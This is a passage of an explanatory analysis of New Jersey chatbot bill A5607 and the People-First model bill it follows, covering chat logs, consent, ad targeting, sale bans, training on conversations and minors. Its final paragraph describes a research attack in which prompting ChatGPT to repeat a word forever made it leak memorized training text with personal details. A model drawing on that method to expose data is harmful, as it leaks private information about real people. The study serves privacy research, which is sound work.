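# Chat log privacy rules in New Jersey's chatbot bill A5607

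## The bill, its source and its definitions

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 is a proposed state law on chatbots, the programs that answer people in conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Much of it concerns the records of those conversations. The bill would restrict companies' use of the records for advertising, training AI models and profiling users. It would also forbid companies to sell the records or, in most cases, to keep them for more than two years.

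The bill defines a "chat log" as what a user gives a chatbot, what the chatbot answers, and any record of either. A chat log can reveal more than a search history because people explain themselves in conversation. A search for "custody lawyer Trenton" hints at a family dispute, but someone asking a chatbot for help with that dispute might describe the marriage, paste in a partner's messages, attach a bank statement and mention an old hospital stay for depression. The log also includes the chatbot's answer, which may combine these details into a frank estimate of how a judge would see the case.

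Chat logs now exist for a large share of New Jersey residents. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) cites a 2025 Rutgers University study that found 57 percent of state residents had used ChatGPT at least once and 59 percent favored strict regulation of AI.

### Progress through the legislature

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen sponsor A5607, with Anthony Angelozzi as co-sponsor. They introduced it on October 5, 2026. On October 19 the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee, which Danielsen chairs, advanced it by a vote of five to one, with one abstention.

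Support for the bill was a little weaker than the vote count suggests. Pizarro (2026), in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*, reports that Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted yes "for now" and said she had reservations. Antwan McClellan, a Republican, voted no. Paul Kanitra, also a Republican, abstained after a remark about cavemen who had not discovered fire and were trying to stomp it out. The committee voted without resolving questions about the bill's effectiveness, including its geographic scope.

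The bill went the same day to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and it was still there on November 17, when Giella described the remaining steps. The committee can advance it as written or with amendments. The full Assembly and then the Senate would have to pass it before Governor Mikie Sherrill could sign or veto it. Giella mentions no matching Senate bill, which would let both chambers work on the proposal at once.

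### The data duties in outline

Pizarro reprints the official statement that accompanies A5607, which briefly summarizes the bill's provisions. The statement lists the duties but doesn't define any terms, and it describes the conditions for some duties only as "under certain circumstances." More detailed wording in this and later sections therefore comes from the January 2026 model bill that New Jersey's sponsors drew on, and the text of A5607 may differ from it. In the table, the details on advertising, training, minors and profiling come from the model bill.

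| Subject | What a chatbot provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Not use chat logs to decide whether to show a user an ad, which ad to show or how to tailor it |
| Sale | Not sell a user's chat logs |
| Training | Get affirmative consent before training on an adult's data; never train on a minor's |
| Minors | Get a parent's or guardian's consent before processing the data of a child below a set age |
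| Profiling | Not classify a user's personality or behavior beyond what the user's express request requires |
| Other personal data | Use data from outside the conversation to shape answers only if an express request makes it necessary and the user has given affirmative consent |
| Retention | Keep chat logs for two years at most, unless the law requires longer |
| Access | Let users download their own chat logs at any time |
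| Retaliation | Not penalize users for refusing consent to training or for accessing their logs |
| Security | Run a data security program in proportion to the data held |

Other duties concern safety more than privacy. A provider would have to publish certain information about its chatbot, assess it every month for risks of harm to users, and reduce those risks under rules that the state's Attorney General would write.

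A5607 would also treat chatbots as products subject to strict liability, which means a provider would be liable for an injury its chatbot caused even if it had taken all reasonable care.

### The People-First model bill

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model bill, a template that legislators in any state can adopt and adjust. Three advocacy groups published it on January 22, 2026: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group founded in 1994 that does research and litigation; the Consumer Federation of America; and Fairplay, which works on children's safety. One person from each group wrote it. The bill has blanks for local choices, such as whether parental consent should apply below the age of 13 or 18. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) counts more than 70 endorsing organizations,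 including labor unions, consumer groups and an association of bereaved parents. Vermont was the first state where a legislator introduced the bill.

The drafters argue that chatbots have worsened a privacy problem the United States had already failed to solve. Kara Williams, the EPIC lawyer among them, says growing chatbot use is aggravating a national "data privacy crisis" that has lasted for years. The drafters are particularly worried about the use of conversations to target advertising and the use of personal data to make a chatbot behave like a companion. They regard the second practice as a means of manipulation. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a web page introducing the template, goes further and claims that almost all commercial chatbots have key privacy violations. EPIC is an advocacy group, and the only company the page names is Meta, for targeted advertising.

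Winters and colleagues also expected lawsuits, because technology companies' trade groups have sued over earlier state laws. They therefore borrowed language from existing laws and bills where they could and wrote the template to survive constitutional challenges.

Williams testified for A5607 in committee on October 19, and EPIC confirmed the next day that the bill follows the template. The bill seems to be based on the template's January version. In June 2026 Winters and colleagues issued a revision that replaced the rules on "profiling" with narrower ones on "emotional profiling" and no longer required risk assessments to be monthly. The statement on A5607, written months later, still includes the monthly assessments and the January version's reference to a user's "personality or behavioral characteristics."

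A5607 departs from the January template by limiting how long chat logs can be kept to two years instead of ten. The template would also stop government bodies from demanding chat logs without a wiretap warrant, the kind of court order that police need to listen in on calls. The statement on A5607 includes no such rule. The sponsors may have dropped it, or the statement may leave it out.

### Chatbots and their providers

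The model bill defines a chatbot as "any artificial intelligence, algorithmic, or automated system" that generates information as text, audio, images or video in a way that "simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation." The definition sets no minimum for users or revenue. It also does not require modern AI, so an assistant that picks its replies from a script might qualify, though its owner could argue that a canned reply does not "generate" anything.

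A chatbot provider is any person "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot," and a "person" in law can be a company. A user is any natural person of any age, so someone who chats without an account is also a user.

If a garden-supply shop in New Jersey has a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries, the shop is a provider because it makes the chatbot available to customers, even if a software firm wrote all the code. The software firm is also a provider, because it created the chatbot and distributes it. If the firm licenses the language model from a large AI company, that company's position is less clear. The model bill defines a "model" separately, as the system underlying a chatbot, so a company that supplies only the model could argue that it has not created a chatbot. It would plainly be a provider of any chatbot it offered to the public under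 its own name.

A customer who asked the shop about a late delivery of tulip bulbs could demand a download of the conversation. The shop could not sell the conversation or keep it for more than two years, and it would need a data security program. The security duty is lighter when the shop holds less data or less sensitive data, but the model bill has no general exemption for small businesses. Its definition of a provider also does not divide the duties between the shop and the software firm, so they would have to settle by contract who answers the customer and who deletes the log.

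Giella reads A5607 just as broadly: it would cover customer-service and productivity chatbots, and businesses that merely make a chatbot available. The drafters chose this breadth because, in their view, chatbots of every kind can harm people of every age. Ross Barnes, the founder of a British AI consulting firm, supported it on practical grounds, telling Giella that a customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot does not care whether a person or a model gave it and wants to know who is responsible. The drawback is that businesses like the garden shop would take on much the same duties as the maker of a chatbot people confide in.

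### Chat logs, input data and personal data

"Input data" means information that a user provides to a chatbot, whether as text, photos, audio, video or files. A photo of a rash that a user uploads is input data, but a location that the company works out from the user's internet connection is not. Under the rule on other personal data, a chatbot could use the photo freely in its answer but would need consent to use the location.

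A chat log includes input data, the chatbot's answers and any record of either. A single message is enough to make a chat log. Short notes that a chatbot keeps between conversations, such as "user is vegetarian," are harder to classify. If the user said so, the note looks like a record of input data and therefore part of the chat log. A note that the chatbot inferred from a series of recipe requests fits better under personal data.

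"Personal data" is any information that someone could reasonably link, alone or in combination with other information, to an identifiable person or that person's device. Inferences count, so a company's guess that a user is pregnant is personal data even if the user never mentioned it. The definition excludes publicly available information, such as government records and news reports. That exception does not cover biometric data, posts that a user shared only with a chosen audience, or profiles that a company assembles from public information.

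De-identified data also falls outside the definition of personal data, but the model bill requires much more than removing names. The information must not reasonably allow anyone to work out whose it is. The provider must also take the measures necessary to prevent re-identification "at any point," publicly promise to keep the data de-identified and never try to reverse the process, and bind every recipient by contract to the same terms. For example, if a user mentions a rare disease, a small town and an employer, those facts together could identify the user, so the transcript would not count as de-identified even with the name removed.

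The status of a de-identified transcript is less clear. The definition of personal data has an exception for de-identified data, but the definition of a chat log does not. Read literally, this means that a fully anonymous transcript is still a chat log, subject to the limits on sale and retention. A provider could argue that those limits protect "a user's" chat log, and that a transcript nobody can trace no longer belongs to any user. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them matters a good deal to companies with large archives of old conversations.

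### Processing and affirmative consent

"Processing" covers any operation on personal data or input data, by hand or by machine, including using, storing, disclosing, analyzing, changing or deleting it. The definition does not mention the chatbot's answers, although the rules that use it forbid certain processing of whole chat logs, including the answers. A provider that analyzed only the answers might argue that this isn't processing, but an answer that it stores under a user's account is normally personal data anyway.

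Several of the rules depend on "affirmative consent," an opt-in standard under which the company may not act until the user agrees. Under the model bill, the user must give this consent through a clear act in reply to a specific request, and the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The request must stand alone on the screen, describe the practice in plain language, be usable by people with disabilities and be available in every language in which the company offers the chatbot. Refusing must take no more steps than agreeing, and the option to refuse must be at least as prominent.

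A user does not give consent by accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up, or continuing to use the chatbot after a notice appears. Consent is void if the company got it through a misleading statement or a "dark pattern," a screen design that undermines the user's ability to choose.

A sign-up box reading "I agree to the terms, including use of my chats to improve the service" would therefore fail, because it includes the request in a general agreement. So would a bright "Accept" button beside a gray "Manage settings" link that leads to two more screens. A separate screen would probably pass if it explained in a sentence or two how the company would train its models on the user's messages and had "Yes" and "No" buttons of equal size.

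This kind of consent would let a provider use chat logs for some purposes, including training on an adult's conversations. The model bill bans using chat logs to target advertising even with this consent.

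## Limits on advertising and the ban on selling chat logs

A5607 would let chatbot providers keep showing ads but would restrict how they use conversations to choose them. The model bill forbids a provider to process a user's chat log for any of three purposes:

- deciding whether to show the user an ad for a product or service
- deciding which product, service or category of product to advertise to the user
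- customizing an ad or the way the provider presents it

The last item would cover a shoe ad that is shown to everyone but has the headline "Kind to sore knees" only for people who have mentioned their joints. It would also cover delaying the ad until a user sounds discouraged.

A single message counts as a chat log, so the rule applies to an ad based on the sentence a user has just typed as well as to one based on a year of stored conversations. Measuring an ad's results is not on the list, so a provider could probably still check whether people who saw a shoe ad went on to ask about the shoe, as long as it did not use the findings to choose their next ads.

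New Jersey's existing privacy law lets residents opt out of targeted advertising, but the model bill bans this form of it even for users who would consent. The lack of a consent exception looks deliberate, because the same section allows training on an adult's data with affirmative consent. Winters and colleagues revised the model bill in June 2026 but left the advertising rule unchanged.

A5607 probably copies the model bill's advertising rule in full, with all three parts and no consent exception, but this is less certain. The official statement mentions only a ban on processing chat logs "under certain circumstances regarding advertisements." It doesn't mention consent, but that is weak evidence that there is no exception, because it describes the rules on training and minors just as vaguely, and in the model bill those rules do depend on consent. Giella writes that A5607 would "restrict"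 the use of chat logs for advertising but "prohibit" their sale. That wording could mean there is an exception, though the model bill's rule is also only a restriction. After the committee vote, EPIC listed limits on using personal data to target ads among the bill's protections and mentioned no weakening.

### What counts as an advertisement

The model bill defines an advertisement as a statement or image that promotes a good or service, or is meant to raise interest in a brand, and that appears in exchange for something of value. The exchange must be between the chatbot provider and the brand, good or service. The thing of value is usually money, but access to data also counts, so a shoe company that gave the provider its customer list in return for a promotion would still be advertising.

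Without such an exchange, a provider can promote what it likes. OpenAI could read a conversation and suggest that a heavy user upgrade to a paid plan, since no other company pays for the suggestion. The garden-supply shop's chatbot could recommend the shop's own tulip bulbs. The software firm that built the chatbot is a less clear case, because it is also a provider and the shop pays it. The sensible reading is that the shop pays for software, not for the display of bulbs, but the definition is not explicit about this.

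Commissions are a harder case. If a retailer gives the provider a share of every sale that begins in a chat, the provider could argue that the retailer is paying for sales, not display. A court might well reject that argument, since the provider still earns money by showing the user the product. A campaign ad for a candidate would probably fall outside the definition, because a candidate is not a good or service and is probably not a brand.

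The rule also covers ads shown outside the chatbot. A company that runs both a chatbot and a social network would break the rule if it used chatbot conversations to pick ads for the social network.

### An example: knee pain and running shoes

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their knees hurt after running and asks which shoes might help. The table applies the model bill's advertising rule to five things the user might then see.

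| What the user sees | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A paid shoe ad matched to the question | Forbidden | The provider used the chat log to choose the product |
| A paid shoe ad based on last month's chats about marathon training | Forbidden | A stored conversation is still a chat log |
| The same paid shoe ad that every user sees | Allowed | The provider did not use the chat log |
| A paid shoe ad based on a purchase at a sports shop | Allowed | The purchase record comes from outside the chat |
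| An unpaid recommendation of a shoe in the answer | Allowed | Without payment it is not an advertisement |

The limit on ads based on past chats leaves room for a workaround. A provider might have labeled a user "runner" months ago to improve its answers and now want to use that label for ads. The rule protects the chat log, but an inferred label may count only as personal data. If the provider inferred the label in order to sell ads, it broke the rule when it did so. If it had another purpose at first, it has a better defense, although the separate limits on profiling might apply to some labels.

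A considerate provider that shows the same ad to everyone would still want to hold it back from somebody who is describing a suicidal friend. To do so, the provider would have to read the conversation and decide whether to display the ad, which the first part of the rule forbids. OpenAI already makes such checks. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company's guardrails assess whether a conversation is suitable for advertising and help keep ads out of sensitive or emotionally vulnerable ones. The news site The Blaze quotes OpenAI as ruling out ads in discussions of health, mental health or politics, so a question about knee pain might bring up no ad today.

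A5607 exempts processing for user safety from its definition of profiling, but its advertising rule contains no such exemption. Read literally, the rule would leave a provider with three choices: show its general ads even in distressing conversations, place them where no conversation has started, or drop them. A court might refuse to punish a provider for withholding an ad. Legislators could also settle the matter by adding a sentence that allows providers to use chat logs to withhold ads.

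The ad based on a shop purchase passes this rule but could violate the model bill's limit on using outside personal data to shape a chatbot's "outputs." A sales pitch that the chatbot writes itself would be an output, but a banner under the answer arguably is not.

The provider may read everything in the chat about the user's knees to make the unpaid recommendation. Enforcement could be difficult if the recommended brand also buys general ads from the provider, since an investigator would have to find out whether the brand had also paid for the recommendation.

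### What counts as selling a chat log

The model bill forbids providers from selling a user's chat logs. Winters and colleagues define selling broadly, as exchanging personal data or input data for money or anything else of value. The definition also covers making the data, or its use, available to a third party.

A provider would plainly break this rule by selling conversations about joint pain to a drug company or trading them for cheaper computing. The second half of the definition does not mention payment, so a provider that gave transcripts to a university for free might also be "selling" them.

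The definition has three exclusions:

- **Processors.** A provider may pass data to a company that handles it on the provider's behalf, such as a cloud host that stores the garden shop's chats. If the host began to mine the chats for its own business, the exclusion would no longer fit.
- **Disclosures the user directs.** A user could ask the chatbot to book a physical therapist and send along a summary of the knee problem. The provider would still need affirmative consent.
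- **Information the user has made public.** This covers personal data that a user deliberately released through a mass medium without limiting the audience.

The exclusion for user-directed disclosures does not seem to let a provider sell chat logs just by getting the user's consent. A user who clicks "Yes" to "May we sell your chats to our partners?" has agreed to the sale, but has hardly directed the company to send the chats anywhere or used the chatbot to deal with those partners. The ban applies only to providers, so a user could download their own chat log, as the bill would entitle them to do, and sell it.

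A new kind of ad would test the same exclusion. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business sponsors and that a user can talk to after clicking an ad in ChatGPT. Someone who clicks on a shoe company's ad and types a question to its agent is knowingly dealing with a third party. The click alone would probably not be affirmative consent, so OpenAI might need to show an extra screen before passing the message on. If OpenAI also sent the agent the earlier conversation about knee pain, it would need the user's direction and consent for that too.

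None of the exclusions covers a merger or a bankruptcy, so the buyer of a failing chatbot company's assets might not be able to acquire its chat logs. The bill also doesn't define "third party", so it is unclear whether a sister company under the same owner would count.

The ban covers chat logs, not all the personal data a provider holds. For example, a provider could sell a list of users' device identifiers without breaking the ban if the list contained nothing from the conversations.

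### Current practice at Meta, OpenAI and Google

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads. Winters and colleagues cite the announcement in both versions of the template as proof that chat-based advertising has already begun. The rule would stop the practice in New Jersey, even when the ads appear on Instagram, because Meta would be the chatbot provider and the conversation would be a chat log. Meta could still choose ads based on a user's activity on Instagram itself, such as the accounts they follow.

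OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

A ChatGPT ad appears below an answer and carries a "sponsored" label. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, the system that picks the ad considers the context and intent of the current conversation, the ad's text and the web page it links to. Advertisers can add "context hints" that describe the conversations in which their product would be relevant. If several ads qualify, OpenAI ranks them by factors that include relevance and the advertisers' bids. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that the system can follow a user's intent over several messages, so someone who first mentions knee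 pain and only later asks about prices could still get a shoe ad.

ChatGPT users can turn ad personalization on or off. When it is on, OpenAI chooses ads using signals that include past chats and ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. When it is off, OpenAI still matches ads to the current topic and uses limited information such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

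The model bill would forbid both settings, because both use the chat log. In New Jersey, OpenAI would have to choose ads by location, device or other data from outside the chat, or show everyone the same ones. It would also have to reconsider a format it began testing in October, in which ads appear while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI could probably show an ad with every image if it did not have to read the request to know that an image was coming, but it could not choose an ad for garden furniture to go with a picture of a patio.

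OpenAI says that it never sells users' data to advertisers or shows them conversations. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI therefore doesn't sell chat logs in the ordinary sense, but the template's definition of selling also includes making the "use" of data available to a third party. An advertiser that pays to reach people who are discussing sore knees gets some use out of their conversations without seeing them. The wording could support this reading, though it is a stretch. If a court accepted it, ads matched to a conversation would violate the ban on sales as well as the advertising rule.

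OpenAI's "never sell" promise has also been questioned since the company changed its privacy policy on sharing device IDs and similar identifiers for users who do not opt out. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* calls the change a departure from the promise but accepts that the new policy does not authorize sales. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* concludes that the promise is intact "in letter" and highlights the data that advertisers send to OpenAI. PPC Land's reading fits the known facts better, but the data flows are growing on either reading.

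Neither flow would necessarily violate the bill's chat log rules. An advertiser could tell OpenAI that a user had bought running shoes, and OpenAI could use that information to choose an ad. Companies that could no longer use conversations might collect more purchase histories and device identifiers instead.

Google sells ads beside its search results and also offers a chatbot, Gemini. The bill's effect on its advertising would depend largely on which replies count as simulated conversation. A list of links in reply to "running shoes knee pain" does not simulate a conversation, so the query would not be a chat log and Google could match ads to it. An AI-written reply that invites follow-up questions looks much more like a chatbot. Google could therefore be allowed to match ads to a person's query in one part of its service but not to the same query in another.

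### Who pays for free chatbots

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* argues that ads help pay for the expensive computing that keeps its free tier and low-cost Go plan fast and reliable. People who dislike ads can buy a Plus or Pro subscription, or stay on the free tier without ads and accept fewer messages a day. On this view, a limit on ads would mainly hurt people who cannot afford to subscribe.

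OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on August 31 that ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, while ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, although the average includes subscribers and people in countries that had no ads yet. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and businesses.

Since the bill would allow untargeted ads, OpenAI would lose the difference between what advertisers pay for a matched ad and what they pay for an untargeted one. That difference could be large. In one early result that OpenAI publicized from its measurement partners, WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less to win a customer through ChatGPT than through its usual mix of search ads. OpenAI had an incentive to choose flattering examples, and the comparison is with search ads, not with untargeted ads in ChatGPT.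 Still, the result suggests that advertisers value reaching people in the middle of a relevant conversation.

The bill's supporters reply that companies should not make money from these conversations at all. Kara Williams of EPIC told the Assembly committee that A5607 would limit providers' ability to "continue exploiting users' personal data." Pizarro reports that Beverly Brown Ruggia, who spoke for the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, said of chatbot safety in general, "We can't rely on promises by tech CEOs." Her point applies well to advertising, because OpenAI's exclusion of health topics is a company policy that it can change. OpenAI also decides what counts as health, which matters because a weight-loss company is among its advertisers.

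The supporters have said less about how free chatbots would cover their costs, or why a shoe ad under a question about shoes is harmful. The template's introduction calls targeted advertising harmful and cites lawsuits over emotional manipulation by chatbots, but it gives no example of anyone hurt by a targeted ad. The rule treats ads based on months of intimate conversation the same as ads matched to a single shopping question, though the privacy argument is much stronger against the first kind.

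A consent exception would let users draw that distinction for themselves, but without other changes to the bill, a provider could reserve a decent free service for users who agreed to matched ads. The model bill forbids providers to penalize people who refuse to let their chats be used for training, but it does not protect people who refuse ads. The flat ban prevents providers from applying this pressure, but it also takes the choice away from people who would like to see a shoe ad when they ask about shoes.

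## Training on chat logs, and the rules for minors

The model bill lets adults accept or refuse the use of their chat logs for training, a choice it does not give them for advertising. It bans training on the conversations of anyone under 18. A provider would also need a parent's consent before processing any messages from a child below an age that each state chooses.

### How conversations become training data

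A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine what words it is likely to produce next. Companies set most of them by training the model on websites, books and other documents. They use conversations mainly later, to improve how the model answers people.

The company first collects conversations from users whose settings allow it. Software filters out spam and tries to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. Reviewers, who may be people or other AI models, compare answers and sometimes write better ones. Finally, in fine-tuning, the company adjusts the model's parameters so that it more often gives answers like the preferred ones. For example, if reviewers preferred replies to custody questions that started with a question about which state the parents lived in, the new model's replies would start that way more often.

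OpenAI described an early version of this process in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors worked with prompts that customers had submitted or the contractors had written. The company filtered the prompts for personal information, then trained on sample answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and rankings of competing answers to roughly 33,000.

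These filters only partly protect people. Software can easily find a phone number, but other details in a message may still identify its writer. A human reviewer may also read the message even if it never reaches the final training set.

The model bill restricts processing a chat log "for training purposes," so a provider would also need consent before it filtered conversations or sent them to reviewers for training.

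### Consent for adults

Winters and colleagues require a provider to get an adult's affirmative consent, a clear yes to a separate request, before processing that adult's chat log or personal data for training. A5607 very likely contains the same rule. According to the official statement that Pizarro reprints, providers may not penalize users who refuse consent to training, a protection that would make little sense if providers did not have to ask. EPIC also lists limits on training among the bill's privacy protections.

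The template defines training as using input data "to adjust or modify a model." This covers fine-tuning on a user's messages, photos or files. It doesn't cover a chatbot's memory, because storing the note "user is vegetarian" and rereading it before suggesting a recipe doesn't change the model's parameters. A company could also test two finished versions of a chatbot on old conversations, as long as it didn't then use those conversations to change either version.

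The definition of training has two gaps. It covers only input data, meaning what the user provides, so a provider could argue that training on the chatbot's answers alone doesn't count, even though an answer often repeats what the user said. It also covers only a "model," meaning the system underlying a chatbot, so a company could argue that the rule doesn't apply if it uses conversations to train something else, such as a program that ranks search results. Legislators could close both gaps by defining training as the use of a chat log to adjust any AI system.

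A drafting error leaves 18-year-olds out of both rules if the bill is read very literally. The ban covers users "under 18" and the consent rule covers users "over 18." A court would almost certainly treat 18-year-olds as adults whose consent the provider needs.

### What the safety exception allows

Under the template, training does not include:

- testing to identify risks of harm to users
- adjusting a model to address risks that the provider has identified
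- anything necessary to comply with the bill or required by another law

A provider would not need training consent for these. Suppose it discovers that its chatbot has told several people to stop taking their heart medication. It could search other users' conversations for the same mistake and fine-tune the model on those conversations to refer people to their doctor instead. If it could use only conversations from users who had agreed to training, it might miss most of the dangerous answers.

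The exception could be broad, because the January version does not define "harm to users" and leaves the Attorney General to describe the risks. A wrong answer about taxes can cost a user money, and a bad recipe can make them ill, so a provider might present much of its ordinary quality work as harm reduction. The bill's strict liability would encourage this by giving providers a reason to correct any error that might injure someone, and its duty to assess and reduce risks every month would bring some of that work under the exception for legal compliance.

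The wording requires the provider to have identified a risk before it adjusts the model, and the adjustment must address that risk. A provider that found 4,000 conversations containing dangerous drug advice could defend training on them, but it would have trouble justifying the use of another ten million conversations about recipes and spreadsheets.

The exception mentions only harm to users, which is narrower than a safety team would want. If a user asks how to poison a neighbor, training the model to refuse protects the neighbor, who may never have used the chatbot. Under its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safety systems, even if the user has turned ordinary training off. Some of that work concerns danger to other people, so Anthropic might have to argue that a separate program for detecting misuse is not a "model" under the bill.

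The June revision by Winters and colleagues has a narrower list of dangers for its risk assessments: death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies that need urgent treatment, emotional dependence and compulsive use. It does not apply that list to the training exception. New Jersey's legislators could do so and add serious harm to third parties.

### No penalty for refusing

A provider could not discriminate or retaliate against a user for refusing to allow training, as the statement on A5607 confirms. The template's examples include denying a product or service, charging a different price and providing lower quality.

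A provider would almost certainly break the rule if it charged $20 a month for a chatbot but only $12 to subscribers who let it train on their chats. Users who refused would pay $8 more for the same service. The provider could call the $8 a discount for sharing data, but it would still be charging different prices depending on whether the user agreed. Offering extra messages or a faster model to people who agreed would break the rule for the same reason.

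The provider could still sell a basic plan and a better one, as long as subscribers to both could refuse training at no cost. AI companies commonly promise business customers that they will not train on their data by default, and business plans may cost more than consumer ones. An individual who had to buy a business plan to avoid training would be paying to refuse. This would not be the case if she could also refuse on the consumer plan, because the extra money would then have to be for something else, such as administrative tools.

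Some features cannot work without training. For example, a writing assistant might fine-tune a private copy of a model on a novelist's drafts to learn her style. If she refused consent, the provider could not supply the feature, but the rule, read literally, would forbid the provider from denying her the service. A court would probably accept that the provider was not retaliating, but the template has no exception for this case.

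The rule reflects a judgment that consent is not freely given if refusing costs money, particularly for people who can't spare $8 a month. It disadvantages users who would accept training on their chats in return for a discount. Providers could still explain the benefits of training, but they could not offer a better plan in exchange for consent.

### Parental consent and the ban on training with minors' data

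The model bill has separate rules for processing minors' data and for training on it. Both apply if the provider "knows or should know" the user's age. Winters and colleagues let each state choose whether to require parental consent below age 13 or below 18, but they set the age threshold for training at 18 in every state.

| User's age | Parental consent if the state chooses 13 | Parental consent if the state chooses 18 | Training |
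|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Needed | Needed | Forbidden |
| 13 to 17 | Not needed | Needed | Forbidden |
| 18 or older | Not needed | Not needed | Allowed with the user's own consent |

The official statement on A5607 does not mention minors, but the bill evidently includes some protection for them, since Giella writes that it would restrict the use of children's personal data. Her summary does not give an age or mention a complete ban on training with minors' data, so it is unclear what age limit the bill sets and whether it includes such a ban.

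The choice of age would determine whether teenagers need a parent's permission to use a chatbot at all. Processing includes using and storing input data, so a chatbot has to process a message to answer it. If New Jersey chose 18, a 15-year-old would need permission to get help with chemistry homework. If it chose 13, she would not need permission, and the provider still could not train on her questions.

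Parents might welcome the higher age, because a teenager can confide in a chatbot for months without their knowledge. But some teenagers want advice about a violent parent, or about being gay in a hostile home, and could not safely ask for permission. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the technology policy group Public Knowledge, raises a related objection to a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. That bill would have banned chatbots for users under 18 unless companies could ensure that no harmful conversations took place. Public Knowledge agreed that such a limit could unjustly restrict young people's free expression. A parental consent rule is milder than a ban, but it has the same effect on teenagers whose parents refuse.

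The consent rule also lacks an exception for emergencies. If a 12-year-old without parental consent writes that she has taken an overdose, a provider that knows her age could not process the message to show her a crisis line. It also could not keep or delete her chat log after learning her age, because the template counts both storage and deletion as processing. A court is unlikely to forbid both, but legislators could easily add exceptions for emergencies, deletion and finding out a user's age. They might also explain how a provider should check that the person giving consent is a parent.

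In testimony for a similar Maryland bill, SB 827, Fairplay argues that the training ban targets business incentives that push providers to build emotionally manipulative chatbots. If a child's long, intimate conversations can improve the next model, the provider has one more reason to prolong them. The argument is plausible but limited, since a provider can also profit from a child's attention through subscriptions or general ads. The ban also protects minors from a decision whose effects they may not understand and, once training is over, may not be able to reverse.

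Few legislators had proposed this protection when the template appeared. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), an overview of state chatbot legislation, reports limits on training with minors' data in only a smaller subset of proposals. It lists Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont as states with proposed restrictions on training data.

The template forbids training if the user "is" under 18, which seems to mean under 18 at the time of training. So a provider could wait until a user turned 18 and then ask for consent to train on her old conversations. A5607 lets providers keep chat logs for only two years, so the conversations would go back to her 16th birthday at most.

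### The defaults of four companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all train on consumers' conversations, and none of the terms they published in 2025 would clearly meet the template's standard. Companies often revise such terms. The table covers ordinary adult accounts in the United States, not business accounts.

| Company | Policy in 2025 | Under the model bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | Fails, because silence counts as agreement |
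| Anthropic | Asks Claude users to choose, with the switch already set to allow training | Probably fails, because a user can agree without touching the switch |
| Google | Uses some Gemini conversations while the "Keep Activity" setting is on, as it is by default for adults | Fails, because silence counts as agreement |
| Meta | Trains on conversations with Meta AI and offers no general switch to stop it | Fails, because the user has no choice to make |

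Anthropic came closest to complying with the template. Until August 2025, it did not generally train on consumers' chats. It then asked existing users to choose whether to allow training, in a notice with a large "Accept" button for the new terms and a smaller training switch that was already on. It could comply by putting the training question on its own screen with neither answer preselected.

OpenAI's terms also allow it to train on a whole conversation if the user rates one of the answers, even when the user has opted out of training. Clicking a thumbs-down icon is a clear act, but it expresses an opinion about an answer, so OpenAI would need to ask separately for permission to train on the conversation.

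In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents turn off training for a linked teenager's account. Under the model bill, OpenAI would have to keep training off for every user it knew to be under 18, whether or not a parent had linked an account. Anthropic requires Claude's consumer users to be at least 18, but this avoids the issue of training on minors' chats only if Anthropic finds and removes younger users.

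In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University reached a similar conclusion about a wider group of companies. They studied the privacy policies and related documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and used questions based on California's consumer privacy law to classify what each company told users about collecting, using and keeping their data.

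All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The data could include health details, biometric information and uploaded files. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats, and some companies combined conversations with data from their other products. King and colleagues also found that the policies often left out essential information. They recommended opt-in consent for training and automatic filtering of personal information. The model bill would require only the first.

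The study shows what companies reserve the right to do, but it does not measure how much user data they use. A company whose policy permits training on every conversation may use only a small sample. The vagueness of these policies is still a problem for users, who cannot tell whether a company trains on all conversations or only some.

### Whether a model can reveal a conversation

The case for consent is stronger if a model can repeat text from its training data. Researchers call this memorization and have demonstrated it many times, though mostly with public text.

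In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It often eventually switched to other text, which they compared with a huge collection of web pages. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched the web pages exactly. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9 percent contained memorized details such as contact information.

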